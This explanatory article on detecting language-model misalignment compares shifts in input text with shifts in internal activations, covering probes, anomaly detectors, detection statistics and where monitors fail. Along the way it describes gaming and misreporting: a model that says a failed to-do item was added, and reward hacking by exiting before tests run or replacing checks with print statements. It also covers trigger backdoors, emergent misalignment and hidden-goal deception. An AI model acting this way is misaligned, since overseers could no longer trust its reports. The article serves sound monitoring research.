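# Shift in inputs versus shift in internal activations as signals of misalignment

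## What are shifts in inputs, activations and outputs?

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a system handles now and the data in an earlier reference set. Engineers who run a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots and coding agents, can look for a shift in three places: the input text, the numbers the network computes while processing that text (its activations), and the output text. A shift may be a sign of misalignment, which is behaviour that departs from what the model's developers or users intended. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) point out in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* that many misaligned behaviours occur in situations unlike those of training. Others appear after further training has changed the model itself. Checking inputs is easy and needs no access to the model's internals.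 Activations are harder to access and interpret, and engineers check them in the hope of getting an earlier warning or catching failures that don't show in the text.

### From text to activations and back

A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It looks up each token in a table to get its embedding, which is a vector, or list of numbers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the model's stack of layers as making a series of additions to this vector. In each layer, an attention block gathers information from the current token and the ones before it, and a feed-forward block then transforms the result at each token separately. Both blocks read the running vector, called the residual stream, and add their output to it. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector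 into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The program draws the next token from these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

Activations are the intermediate numbers along this path. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studies a model with 32 layers and a residual stream 4,096 numbers wide. In that model, a prompt of 100 tokens produces about 13 million numbers in the residual stream alone. Researchers often read only one layer at the last token of the prompt, because only that position has access to the entire text.

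An input shift might be a wave of prompts in a new language or on a new subject. An activation shift might be a movement of the average vector at some layer. An output shift can be measured in the model's words or in the probabilities it computes before producing them. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) used both measures, counting misaligned answers among sampled responses and recording the log-probability that the model gave to misaligned options. The second measure is finer, since a probability can rise while every sampled answer still looks normal. Various formulas measure the size of a shift, and all of them compare current data with a chosen reference set.

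### Two causes of activation shift

A network's activations are a deterministic function f_θ(x) of the input tokens x and the weights θ, which are the numbers fixed by training. Apart from small rounding differences between computers, the activations can therefore shift only if the tokens or the weights change. *The Agent Knew* (2026) uses this determinism in a proof about what monitors can detect.

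When a model's weights are fixed, its activations change only if the text changes. An input monitor therefore has a fair chance of detecting the shift, because the change is in the text it reads. Whether the activations would reveal anything more than the text does is a separate question.

If a model's weights change but its input text stays the same, an input monitor cannot detect the change. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) created this case in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*. They fine-tuned four models (trained finished models further on small specialised datasets). Every ten training steps, they ran the same 115 prompts through the current version of each model and averaged the activations. Because the prompts never varied, the input shift was zero, and any movement in the activations came from the weights. This kind of movement is called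 representation drift.

Such drift can reveal a lot about the fine-tuning. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder et al., 2025) compared models' activations before and after fine-tuning on the first five tokens of 10,000 pieces of ordinary text. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the average difference decoded to words such as "stocks" and "investments", although the text was unrelated to finance. An AI agent given these clues did more than twice as well at identifying the broad purpose of the fine-tuning as agents that could only chat with the models. However, the trace may be partly an artefact of very uniform training data, since mixing unrelated text into that data mostly removed it.

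The two causes are easy to mix up. Chat models receive their prompts inside a template, with special markers for whose turn it is, while the base models they are built from usually receive plain text. Subtracting the base model's activations from the chat model's under these conditions combines the effects of changing x and θ. Nakamura (2026), in *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly*, measured how much this matters by running both versions of three models on both formats. For Llama 3.1 8B, it took about 46 independent directions to account for 95% of the change in activations when the formats differed, but 12 when both versions received the template.

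The causes become mixed again in a long response. Altered weights may change the first word, which then becomes part of the text, so the two versions of the model process different input from then on. This is a good reason to measure at the end of the prompt, before the model has written anything, as Nghiem and colleagues did.

### Misalignment and some of its forms

Researchers define alignment in several incompatible ways. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), much current work defines it only as "ensuring that AI behaves as intended", because scientists still know little about what goals or values, if any, these systems have. Under this definition, misalignment is any departure from the intended behaviour, even a trivial one. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives the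 example of a model that recommends walking to the car wash, overlooking that the car has to be there too.

Deception is a more serious form, in which the model misleads the user about something it has better information about. In one test conversation from Feng and colleagues, the assistant tries to add "buy groceries" to a to-do list, gets an error, and tells the user that the task is on the list.

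A backdoor is a behaviour that someone has trained into a model and that appears only when a particular trigger is present. Kulumba and colleagues studied a model with a harmless backdoor. When an English prompt ends with three Latin words, the model continues in French about 99% of the time. A backdoor can also hide misalignment. Betley and colleagues report models that give misaligned answers only when the user's message contains a trigger such as a specific word.

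Betley and colleagues studied emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it behave harmfully in many other situations. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every solution had a security hole. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers to 20% of a set of selected questions unrelated to code, compared with 0% for the original. When a user said they were bored, one such model suggested going through the medicine cabinet for expired medication that might make them woozy.

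*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) defines reward hacking as earning a high score by exploiting the evaluation instead of doing the task. In a simple example from *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), a model asked to write a function that passes some tests writes one that exits immediately with the success code, before any test has run. In the experiments of *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), the model had permission to edit the tests and replaced the checks with print statements that could never fail.

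### A shift need not be harmful, and harm need not be a shift

None of these definitions includes a change in distribution. A detector that measures shift is therefore using it as a proxy for misalignment. There are four possible combinations, because shift and misalignment can each be present or absent.

| Case | Example | An alarm based on shift |
|---|---|---|
| Shifted and harmless | Users start to chat in a language that is missing from the reference set | False alarm |
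| Shifted and harmful | An oddly worded prompt gets dangerous instructions out of the model | Correct alarm, if the detector is sensitive enough |
| Unshifted and harmful | A model has always lied about failed tool calls, and the reference set is full of those lies | No alarm, and a missed failure |
| Unshifted and harmless | An ordinary question gets an ordinary answer | No alarm, correctly |

The false alarms are a practical problem. Feng and colleagues machine-translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili and gave them to a guard model, a language model fine-tuned to classify conversations as safe or unsafe. The guard model flagged none of them. The researchers then added a score based on Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far the guard model's activations lie from their average on familiar safe conversations (the reference data), adjusted for how much those activations vary in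 each direction. The guard model and the score together flagged 98.4% of the Swahili conversations. Adding twenty Swahili examples to the reference data reduced this to 7.6%, so the mistake is easy to fix once somebody has noticed it and checked that the conversations are harmless.

When fine-tuning changes a model's weights, the size of the resulting shift can also be a poor measure of misalignment. Nghiem and colleagues found that two fine-tuning runs moved a Llama model equally far along the main direction of drift, but one of the resulting models gave misaligned answers 4.0% of the time and the other 29.2%.

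The model that always lied is harder to catch, and making the detector more sensitive doesn't help. A shift detector measures differences from a reference set, and this model's reference set already contains its lies. Catching it requires a better reference set or labelled examples of lying.

### Anomaly detectors and probes

An anomaly detector needs only normal examples for training. It flags whatever does not resemble them, so in principle it can detect a failure that nobody has thought of, but its flag does not show what is wrong with a case, or whether anything is wrong. A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, trained on labelled activations to predict one property. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) uses both anomaly detectors fitted only to activations from trusted prompts and a probe trained on a set of misconceptions and correct statements.

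A probe is trained to detect the distinction marked by its labels and may miss closely related ones. Kulumba and colleagues used 30 pairs of sentences to train probes at every layer to tell French text from English. The probes recognised real French at every layer, but when the Latin trigger was about to make the model write French, they still classified the prompt as English through most of the middle and later layers.

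Text monitors also differ in whether they need labelled examples. Perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is under a language model, needs only normal text for reference, while the guard model of Feng and colleagues was trained on about 85,000 labelled conversations. This matters for any comparison between inputs and activations, because if a probe trained with labels outperforms perplexity, the labels may explain the difference.

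### AUROC, false positive rate and recall

Detectors usually produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a score counts as an alarm. Suppose a detector scores ten conversations, four of which are bad.

| Score | Conversation |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | Bad |
| 0.85 | Harmless |
| 0.80 | Bad |
| 0.60 | Bad |
| 0.50 | Harmless |
| 0.40 | Bad |
| 0.40 | Harmless |
| 0.30 | Harmless |
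| 0.20 | Harmless |
| 0.10 | Harmless |

With a threshold of 0.55, the detector flags three of the four bad conversations, a recall of 75%. It also flags one of the six harmless ones, a false positive rate of 17%. If that is too many false alarms, a threshold of 0.90 removes them all, but recall falls to 25%. (Some papers give the false negative rate, which is 100% minus recall.)

AUROC, which needs no threshold, is the chance that a random bad case scores above a random harmless one, with ties counting half. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, writes it as Pr(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ Pr(S⁺ = S⁻), where S⁺ is the score of a bad case and S⁻ that of a harmless one. The table has 4 × 6 = 24 such pairs. The bad conversation at 0.95 scores above all six harmless ones, those at 0.80 and 0.60 score above five each, and the one at 0.40 scores above three and ties with one. The total is 19.5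 out of 24, an AUROC of 0.81, where random guessing would give 0.5. Even with this fairly good AUROC, an operator who allows no false alarms misses three of the four bad conversations.

For this reason, many evaluations fix the false positive rate first and then report recall at that rate. Feng and colleagues set their threshold so that 1% of familiar safe conversations exceed it, or about 22 of the 2,160 in their test set. That rate holds only for conversations of that kind, which is how the same threshold could produce many false alarms in Swahili.

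### Three meanings of "earlier"

One signal can be earlier than another in the sense that it takes fewer samples to detect. If a model misbehaves in one response out of a hundred, an observer has to read about 300 responses for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A change in activations that occurs on every prompt could show up in far fewer samples, if it is large compared with the usual variation between prompts.

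The signal can also come at an earlier training checkpoint, which is a version of the model saved partway through training. Nghiem and colleagues' monitor predicts the share of misaligned answers from drift in the activations, and both the predicted and the measured share count as dangerous above 6%. In 20 of 24 dangerous runs, the predicted share crossed 6% at or before the checkpoint where the measured share did. Because ties count, this is weaker evidence of advance warning than it may sound. The lead time is the interval between the two crossings, and it depends on both thresholds. A team that called a model dangerous only above 10% misaligned answers could get a longer lead time from the same monitor with its alarm still at 6%.

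In the last meaning, an earlier signal is one that comes at an earlier token or step within a single response or task. Gao treats timing as a separate part of any claim about a monitor. In one experiment, Gao reads the activations just after an agent has taken in a tool result containing a hidden malicious instruction, before the agent acts on it. *The Agent Knew* proves a limit on how early such a signal can come. It considers pairs of tasks that are identical until some decisive fact appears, such as a notice that the agent lacks permission. Before that point, the text and therefore the activations are the same in both tasks, so every possible monitor has an AUROC of exactly 0.5.

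A lead can be measured in samples, training steps or tokens, and a lead in one does not imply a lead in another. A monitor that averages over 115 prompts at each checkpoint can stop a bad training run before anyone uses the model, but it does not indicate which of the model's answers will be harmful. A probe that detects the first token of a harmful answer can block that answer, but it may not have detected anything at any checkpoint before the model began to produce such answers.

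## Can activations reveal anything that the input does not already contain?

In principle, activations cannot reveal any fact about a case that is missing from the input, because the network computes them from that input. This limit holds only if the model's weights are fixed and the monitor can read everything the model reads. Activations can still make a fact much easier to find, and a probe may outperform a text monitor for that reason alone.

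### The information ceiling

Gao gives a very short proof. Let O be everything that a text monitor could read at the moment of the check, including the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's messages and the results of any tools. Let Y be the outcome to predict, such as whether the model will carry out a malicious instruction, and let A = f_θ(O) be the activations. Then

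I(Y; A | O) = H(Y | O) − H(Y | O, A) = 0.

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. I is mutual information, which here means the drop in uncertainty about Y when someone who already knows O also learns A. Anyone who knows O and the weights can calculate A, so learning A doesn't change their uncertainty about Y. The two entropies are therefore equal, and the drop is zero.

If a probe raises an alarm whenever a certain unit in layer 15 exceeds 2, a text monitor with its own copy of the model could run the text through the copy, read the same unit and raise the same alarms. Any rule h(A) about the activations A is therefore also a rule h(f_θ(O)) about the text O, so the best possible text monitor is at least as accurate as the best possible probe.

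Random sampling does not give activations information that the input lacks. If a model lies in 30% of its answers to a prompt, the random draws that determine whether it lies happen after the prompt, so the best forecast from either the prompt or its activations is a 30% chance of a lie. Each sampled token then becomes part of the input for the next step.

Gao's proposition is closely related to the data processing inequality, an older result that I(Y; f(X)) ≤ I(Y; X) for any function f. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) applied it to probes on language models. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) had already described an apparent paradox in image classifiers, where linear classifiers predict the label better from deeper layers even though no layer can add information about the label.

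### Usable information

The paradox goes away if the observer has limited computing power. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) use the example of an encrypted message in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. An eavesdropper with unlimited computing power could decrypt the message, so the encrypted and plain versions have the same mutual information with its topic. In practice, only the plain version helps the eavesdropper guess the topic.

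Their definition starts from a set V of prediction rules that the observer is able to use, for example all linear classifiers. H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average prediction error that any rule in V can reach when it sees X, where the error is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true answer. Usable information is the improvement over guessing without X:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

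If V contains every possible rule, usable information is ordinary mutual information and the ceiling applies. With a smaller V, computation can increase usable information. For example, suppose two inputs are each +1 or −1 at random, and Y is whether they agree. A linear classifier that sees the two inputs can do no better than chance, so the usable information is zero. If an earlier step multiplies the inputs, the product is +1 exactly when they agree, and the same type of classifier gets the full one bit.

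*A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) proves that the data processing inequality also fails for an observer who has to learn from a limited number of examples. Gao also cautions that the ceiling does not imply that a text model could learn f_θ with as few samples or as little computing power as a probe needs. The monitored model has already learned f_θ and computes it as it runs, so reading the result adds little delay. In Gao's timing test on a 7-billion-parameter model, copying out one layer's activations caused no measurable delay for a single request and a 0.067% delay for a batch of eight.

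### A shift in two features out of a thousand

Suppose an input has a thousand features, each independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. After a shift, two of them always have the same value. Each feature is still +1 half the time, so a monitor that tracks only the thousand averages cannot detect the shift.

Suppose the network has a unit that multiplies those two features, and the monitor knows which unit it is. The product is +1 half the time before the shift and always +1 after it. Without a shift, the chance of n values of +1 in a row is 2^−n. For n = 5 this is about 0.03, below the usual 5% significance level, so five samples are enough to detect the shift.

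A monitor that has only the inputs and doesn't know which pair to look at must search all 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 pairs. After five samples, one pair in 32, or about 15,600 pairs, will have agreed every time by luck. The Bonferroni correction accounts for this by dividing the 5% allowance by the number of tests, so the search needs 2^−n ≤ 0.05 / 499,500, or 24 samples.

| What the monitor tests | Number of tests | Samples needed |
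|---|---|---|
| One unit, known in advance | 1 | 5 |
| Every residual-stream value at one token, in a model with 32 layers of width 4,096 | 131,072 | 22 |
| Every pair of input features | 499,500 | 24 |

The middle row applies when one of the values is the product and all of them behave like fair coins before the shift. Access to the activations then reduces the number of samples needed by only two, because most of the advantage came from knowing where to look. An input monitor given the right pair of features could multiply them and would also need five samples. In practice, developers usually learn where to look from labelled examples, which are also samples, although they can collect them before deploying the model.

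As the pattern gets more complicated, the number of samples needed grows slowly, but the amount of computation grows quickly. If the shift fixed the product of ten features instead of two, a search would need only 83 samples but would have to test about 2.6 × 10^23 combinations. If a network already computes the right product, this search is unnecessary.

### Accessible and additional information

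A probe that beats a text monitor shows that the information is more accessible in the activations. It doesn't show whether adding the activations would improve an existing text monitor, and they can do so even when a probe on them alone does worse than the monitor. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) describes a hypothetical representation that encodes a word's part of speech only when the word itself is ambiguous, as "run" is. Alone, this representation predicts part of speech less accurately than a simple list of words, because most words have one usual part of speech. Combined with the list, it supplies the part of speech for the ambiguous words.

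Conditional probing trains one probe on the baseline B and the representation φ(X), and another on the baseline with zeros in place of the representation. The difference in performance, Perf([B; φ(X)]) − Perf([B; 0]), estimates how much usable information the representation adds to the baseline. In RoBERTa, a 12-layer language model, the ordinary comparison suggested that part-of-speech information fades in the later layers. Conditional probing showed that only the part already available from the word's embedding fades.

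For a monitor, B would be the features that the text monitor uses. A gain means that the activations add something to that text monitor, but a better text monitor might remove the gain. For this reason, Gao, who found such gains in two of four monitoring experiments, called them "restricted predictive value". *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate* (2026), which studies models that generate human movement, proves that the true gain over a fixed baseline cannot be negative. A measured loss therefore only reflects the difficulty of fitting a larger probe to limited data.

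A method for reading activations can look much more revealing than it is if it isn't compared with a model that reads only the text. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested verbalizers, which are language models that describe another model's activations in words, on factual questions such as which currency a country uses. With Llama 3.1 8B, the better of two verbalizers answered 64% correctly on average. The same model also scored 64% when given only the original text and the question, without any activations. With Ministral 8B, the text-only version did better, by 68% to 61%. A high score on these questions is therefore not evidence that a verbalizer has extracted anything beyond the text.

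### When the network discards the feature

Activations can also be a worse signal than the input. Suppose the network in the thousand-feature example ignores the two features that start to agree. Its activations depend only on the other 998, whose distribution hasn't changed, so they can't reveal the shift no matter how many samples are collected. The search through pairs of input features still finds it after 24 samples.

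Something similar happens in image classifiers. In *Domain Feature Collapse*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025) argue that a classifier trained only on X-rays gains nothing from representing that an image is an X-ray, since every training image is one. They prove that a network that keeps only what its task requires will discard this information completely. They also tested DINOv2, a pretrained image network, with a detector that compares a new image's activations with the nearest ones from familiar images. For images from an entirely different domain, such as handwritten digits among satellite photographs, the false positive rate at 95% recall was 0.9% with the original network. Fine-tuning on a single domain raised it to 25.4%, averaged over ten datasets. For new classes within the same domain, however, fine-tuning lowered the rate from 79.7% to 61.9%.

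Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that two different prompts almost surely produce different activations at the last token. For any given pair of prompts, some weights would make these activations identical, but random initialisation has zero probability of choosing such weights, and ordinary training doesn't lead to them. The researchers compared about 5 billion pairs of real prompts and found no two with the same activations. They also wrote an algorithm that reconstructs a prompt from one layer's activations at every token, and it recovered all 100 test prompts exactly from the small model GPT-2.

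A failed probe on a language model is therefore poor evidence that the information is absent. But a difference between activations can be too small for a practical detector to find. In Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest distance between any two prompts' activations was 0.001 after the first layer and 0.620 after the last. Rounding makes small differences even harder to detect. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) reports that when Llama's activations are stored in 4 bits, nearly identical pairs persist at every depth and become much more common in the last third of the layers. At full precision, such pairs disappear by the middle of the network.

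### Changed weights and missing context

The ceiling assumes that the weights are fixed. Suppose half of a company's servers run a clean model and the other half run a tampered version that lies. The prompt doesn't indicate which version will answer it, but the activations can differ between the two, so they can provide up to one bit of information that the prompt lacks. This advantage disappears if the monitor has a list of which server runs which version.

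The advantage of using activations can be large. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, an AI agent given clues from the activations identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning in 91% of 33 models, using at most five test prompts. Without the clues, an agent identified it in only 39%, even with 50 prompts. Broad fine-tuning of the kind that produces chat models left little or no readable trace, so these figures probably don't apply to it.

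Information in the weights can also be hard to read from activations. Li and colleagues trained a model on biographies of invented people, so the answers to questions about them were in its weights and not in the prompt. Both verbalizers scored 0%. The researchers then trained the verbalizer on the biographies instead, and gave it activations from a model that had never seen them. It answered 12% to 50% of the questions correctly, depending on the topic and method, and those answers can only have come from its own weights.

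The ceiling also assumes that the monitor sees the whole context. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) trains a probe on responses in which the model gives the same factual statement after either an honest or a dishonest system prompt. The probe has to tell which prompt came first. The training data leaves out the last five tokens of each statement, so that the probe cannot rely on whether the statement turns out to be true. A monitor that reads only the response cannot distinguish the two cases, because the words are identical. The activations on those words also depend on the system prompt, so the probe can do better. A monitor that reads the system prompt can identify it directly. Gao therefore asks researchers to declare any context that they withhold from the text monitor.

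Giving a monitor activations instead of text may not keep the text private. The reconstruction algorithm of Nikolaou and colleagues implies that a monitor with the activations at every token and a copy of the model may be able to recover a confidential prompt word for word.

### Do activations expose hidden intent?

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) repeats a common claim that probes can detect "latent deceptive intent", often earlier and more efficiently than text classifiers. Greater efficiency is compatible with the ceiling. A probe can also outperform a particular text classifier without exceeding the ceiling, because that classifier may lack the data or computing power to find what the probe finds.

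The word "latent" is more of a problem, because if the weights are fixed, a probe cannot separate a deceptive case from an honest one with the same full text. Anything it detects must follow from something in the text, even if that is hard to spot. An ordinary prompt would not reveal an intention that came from fine-tuning, but the activations might. The origin of the intention therefore matters in experiments such as those in *Telling FIBS* (2026), which reports effective probes for models that lie about a hidden goal. Any monitor that can read the system prompt has access to a goal written there, but reading the prompt would not reveal a goal trained into the weights.

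A probe may also respond to something other than intent. *Position* (2026) reports that existing deception probes often raise false alarms on sarcasm and recitation, where the words are untrue but nobody is trying to deceive.

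## How is a shift measured, and which measurement needs the fewest samples?

Which measurement needs the fewest samples depends on the type of shift and on how many numbers the test has to compare. In experiments on image classifiers, tests on a network's outputs usually detected a shift with fewer samples than tests on the raw images, and one way of summarising the activations needed fewer still. Nearly all of this evidence concerns ordinary data shift, such as blurred photographs or articles from a different newspaper, rather than misalignment.

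### From a reference set to an alarm

Every method starts from a reference set of cases that the operator accepts as normal. The operator fits the detector to one part of this set and uses the rest to choose the threshold. If the operator used the same cases for both, the threshold would be too low, because a detector gives unusually low scores to the cases it was fitted to. New normal cases would then cause too many false alarms.

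To measure an activation shift, the operator also has to choose a layer and reduce the vectors at all the tokens to a single vector, a step called pooling. The operator can, for example, keep only the last token's vector or use mean pooling, z̄ = (1/S) Σ z_s, where S is the number of tokens and z_s is the vector at token s.

The method then computes a score, and the operator picks a threshold from the scores of the held-out reference cases. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026), a paper on detecting unfamiliar text, follows a common convention of setting the threshold so that 95% of reference cases pass. If the reference set is small, the threshold is uncertain too. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound on how much this can raise the false positive rate of its own detector, which scores whole batches. If the target rate is α and the threshold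 comes from K reference batches, the true rate is at most α + 1/(K + 1). With α = 5% and K = 50, the bound is 7.0%, and the measured rates averaged between 6.4% and 6.8%. The bound applies only if the detector's settings are fixed in advance, without tuning on data known to be shifted.

### Testing a batch or scoring one case

A batch test compares a group of new cases with the reference set and gives one result for the whole group. A single-case score gives a result for each prompt or response. Neither is better in general, because they detect different things.

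Suppose a score has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on normal data, and the operator accepts a false positive rate of 1%, which puts the threshold for a single case at 2.33. If a shift raises every score by 0.5, the single-case detector flags only 3.4% of the shifted cases. The average of 100 scores has a standard deviation of only 0.1, so the same shift moves it by five standard deviations, and a batch test detects the shift 99.6% of the time.

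Now suppose that only one case in the 100 is abnormal and its score rises by 5. The single-case detector catches it 99.6% of the time but also raises about one false alarm among the other 99. The batch average rises by only 0.05, so the batch test detects the change 3.4% of the time. A batch test is therefore better for detecting a model that behaves slightly differently on every prompt, while single-case scores are better for detecting one that rarely does something very unusual.

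The same trade-off appears in real data. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) altered either all the images in a batch or only some. With 100 images, their best method detected 64% of the shifts that affected every image and 25% of those that affected one image in ten. They suggest that checking for outliers one image at a time may work better when only some images are altered.

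### Two tests for a batch

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the distribution of one number, such as one activation, in two samples. For any value z, let F_p(z) be the share of reference cases at or below z, and F_q(z) the same share among the new cases. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two:

Z = max over z of |F_p(z) − F_q(z)|.

For an activation vector, the operator runs one test for each of its K dimensions and, with the Bonferroni correction, raises an alarm only if the smallest p-value is below α/K. (A p-value is the chance of a gap at least this large when nothing has shifted.)

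Suppose that 60% of an activation's reference values and 35% of its new values lie below zero, and that no other threshold gives a larger gap than this 0.25. If the operator tests only this activation, the gap becomes significant at the 5% level with about 60 reference cases and 60 new ones. It takes about 115 of each if the activation is one of 32 tested, and about 190 of each if it is one of 4,096.

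More seriously, if a shift changes only how the dimensions vary together, as when two of the thousand features began to agree, separate Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on each dimension can't detect it with any number of samples. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) proves this more generally. For a given statistic, it constructs shifted distributions that leave that statistic's distribution unchanged, so any test based only on the statistic raises an alarm no more often than it would on normal data.

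Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole vectors instead, so it can detect a change in how activations vary together. It uses a kernel, which is a measure of similarity between two vectors:

k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² / σ).

This is 1 for identical vectors and close to 0 for distant ones. Rabanser and colleagues set σ to the median distance between points. For reference vectors x and new vectors y,

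MMD² = average of k(x, x′) + average of k(y, y′) − 2 × average of k(x, y),

where the first two averages are over pairs of different cases in the same sample. If both samples come from one distribution, vectors are as similar across the samples as within them, and the result is close to zero. To find out whether a positive value is significant, the operator repeatedly shuffles the cases between the two groups, recomputes MMD², and checks how often the shuffled value is as large as the real one.

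MMD's computing time grows with the square of the number of samples, so Rabanser and colleagues ran it on no more than 1,000. They were surprised to find that separate Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests did about as well, despite the heavy correction for multiple testing.

### Three scores for a single case

Perplexity is a score that needs only token probabilities. Hofmann and colleagues give its logarithm as

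−(1/L) Σ log p(y_l | y_<l, x),

where L is the number of tokens in the response, y_l is one of them, y_<l stands for those before it, and x is the prompt. If a model gives three tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the perplexity is the cube root of 2 × 4 × 8, which is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing between four equally likely tokens. Applied to a prompt, perplexity measures input shift. Applied to a model's own response, as here, it measures output shift.

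Mahalanobis distance works on activations. From the reference set, the operator computes the mean vector μ and the covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each activation varies and how the activations vary together. The squared distance of a new vector z is

d² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ).

Take two activations a and b with mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9. The formula becomes

d² = (a² − 1.8ab + b²) / 0.19.

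| Activations (a, b) | Squared distance | Above the 99% threshold of 9.2? |
|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | 2.4 | No |
| (1.5, −1.5) | 45 | Yes |

A value of 1.5 or −1.5 is ordinary for either activation alone. However, the two nearly always rise and fall together, so the reference points form a narrow band around the line a = b. The point (1.5, −1.5) is 2.12 units away from that line, and the standard deviation in that direction is only 0.32, so it is 6.7 standard deviations out. (The threshold of 9.2 assumes that the reference activations follow a normal distribution. If they don't, the operator can use the 99th percentile of the held-out scores.)

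The third score is a projection on a difference-of-means direction, which needs labelled examples of the failure. With μ₀ the mean activation on normal cases and μ₁ the mean on bad ones, the direction is w = μ₁ − μ₀ and the score is

s(z) = wᵀ(z − μ₀) / ‖w‖.

If the known bad cases average (1, −1) in the example, the point (1.5, −1.5) scores 2.12, which is again 6.7 standard deviations. If they average (1, 1), the same point scores 0, as an average normal case would, so the projection misses it.

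Mahalanobis distance covers every direction, which is a disadvantage when there are thousands of them. Hofmann and colleagues write the squared distance, d², as a sum of squared projections, one for each dimension. For a vector of 4,096 normally distributed activations, this sum is about 4,096 in a normal case, and 99% of normal cases stay below about 4,310. A deviation of 6.7 standard deviations in one direction adds only 45, so a detector with a threshold of 4,310 would flag such a case about 3% of the time, while a projection on the right direction would flag it every time. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) similarly reports that only a few dimensions in real networks help to separate unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones, and that it is usually impossible to identify them without examples of the unfamiliar inputs.

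Estimating the covariance matrix also takes a lot of reference data, so a method that needs few new cases to detect a shift may still need many reference cases to set up. For 4,096 activations, the matrix has about 8.4 million separate entries. With 4,096 or fewer reference cases, the estimated matrix has no inverse, and the formula can't be used without some adjustment. Hofmann and colleagues used 100,000 reference texts.

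### Inputs, outputs and activations in image classifiers

In 2018, Rabanser and colleagues made the first broad comparison. They trained classifiers on two sets of small images, the handwritten digits of MNIST and the photographs of CIFAR-10. They then altered the test images in ten ways, including adding noise, rotating or zooming, and removing images of one class, and tested whether various representations of the images had shifted after each alteration. The table gives the percentage of shifts detected at the 5% significance level, by number of new images.

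| What the test compares | 10 | 50 | 100 | 500 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels (Kolmogorov–Smirnov) | 3 | 26 | 36 | 47 | 54 | 72 |
| 32 principal components (Kolmogorov–Smirnov) | 11 | 30 | 36 | 46 | 54 | 63 |
| 32 numbers from an untrained network (MMD) | 20 | 40 | 43 | 53 | 61 | not run |
| The classifier's output probabilities (Kolmogorov–Smirnov) | 19 | 47 | 47 | 65 | 70 | 79 |

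The output probabilities did best overall. Tests on them detected as many shifts with 50 images as tests on the raw pixels did with 500. Part of the reason may be the Bonferroni correction, which requires a p-value below 0.005 for ten output probabilities but below 0.000016 for the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the 32 principal components (the combinations of pixels that vary most) also needed only a small correction and did hardly better than the pixels. The classifier's training probably helped too, by making its outputs sensitive to features that matter for recognising objects.

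The size of the shift made even more difference than the choice of representation. Tests on the output probabilities detected 54% of the large shifts with 20 images, but needed 10,000 images to detect the same share of the small ones. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026) later repeated part of the study and came within 3 to 5 percentage points of the original figures on average. It also found that, with 1,000 images, the tests detected every combined change of image and class on MNIST but only about 60% on CIFAR-10.

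*MAGDiff* (Arnal, Hensel and colleagues, 2024) tested the classifier's hidden layers, which *Failing Loudly* had not done. For every connection in a chosen layer, it multiplied the incoming activation by the connection's weight, and it called the resulting set of numbers an activation graph. It averaged the graphs of the training images in each of ten classes, then described every new image by its ten distances from these averages. The classifier also outputs ten probabilities, so the same Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests with the same correction could be run on the distances and the probabilities. The next table shows the percentage of shifts detected, averaged over several datasets and over noise, blur and geometric changes of various strengths.

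| What the test compares | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation graphs | 7.4 | 17.1 | 27.6 | 40.7 | 54.7 | 71.4 | 80.4 |
| Output probabilities | 4.0 | 9.8 | 15.6 | 24.7 | 35.3 | 49.7 | 59.2 |

Tests on the activation graphs detected more shifts with 200 images than tests on the outputs did with 500. For some shifts the difference was large. When the researchers strongly blurred half of the digits in MNIST samples of 100 images, tests on the activation graphs detected the shift 85% of the time, compared with 1.3% for the outputs. Arnal and colleagues explain that a network can lose information at each layer on the way to its output. For example, if a classifier still recognises a blurred 7, its output may not reveal the blur.

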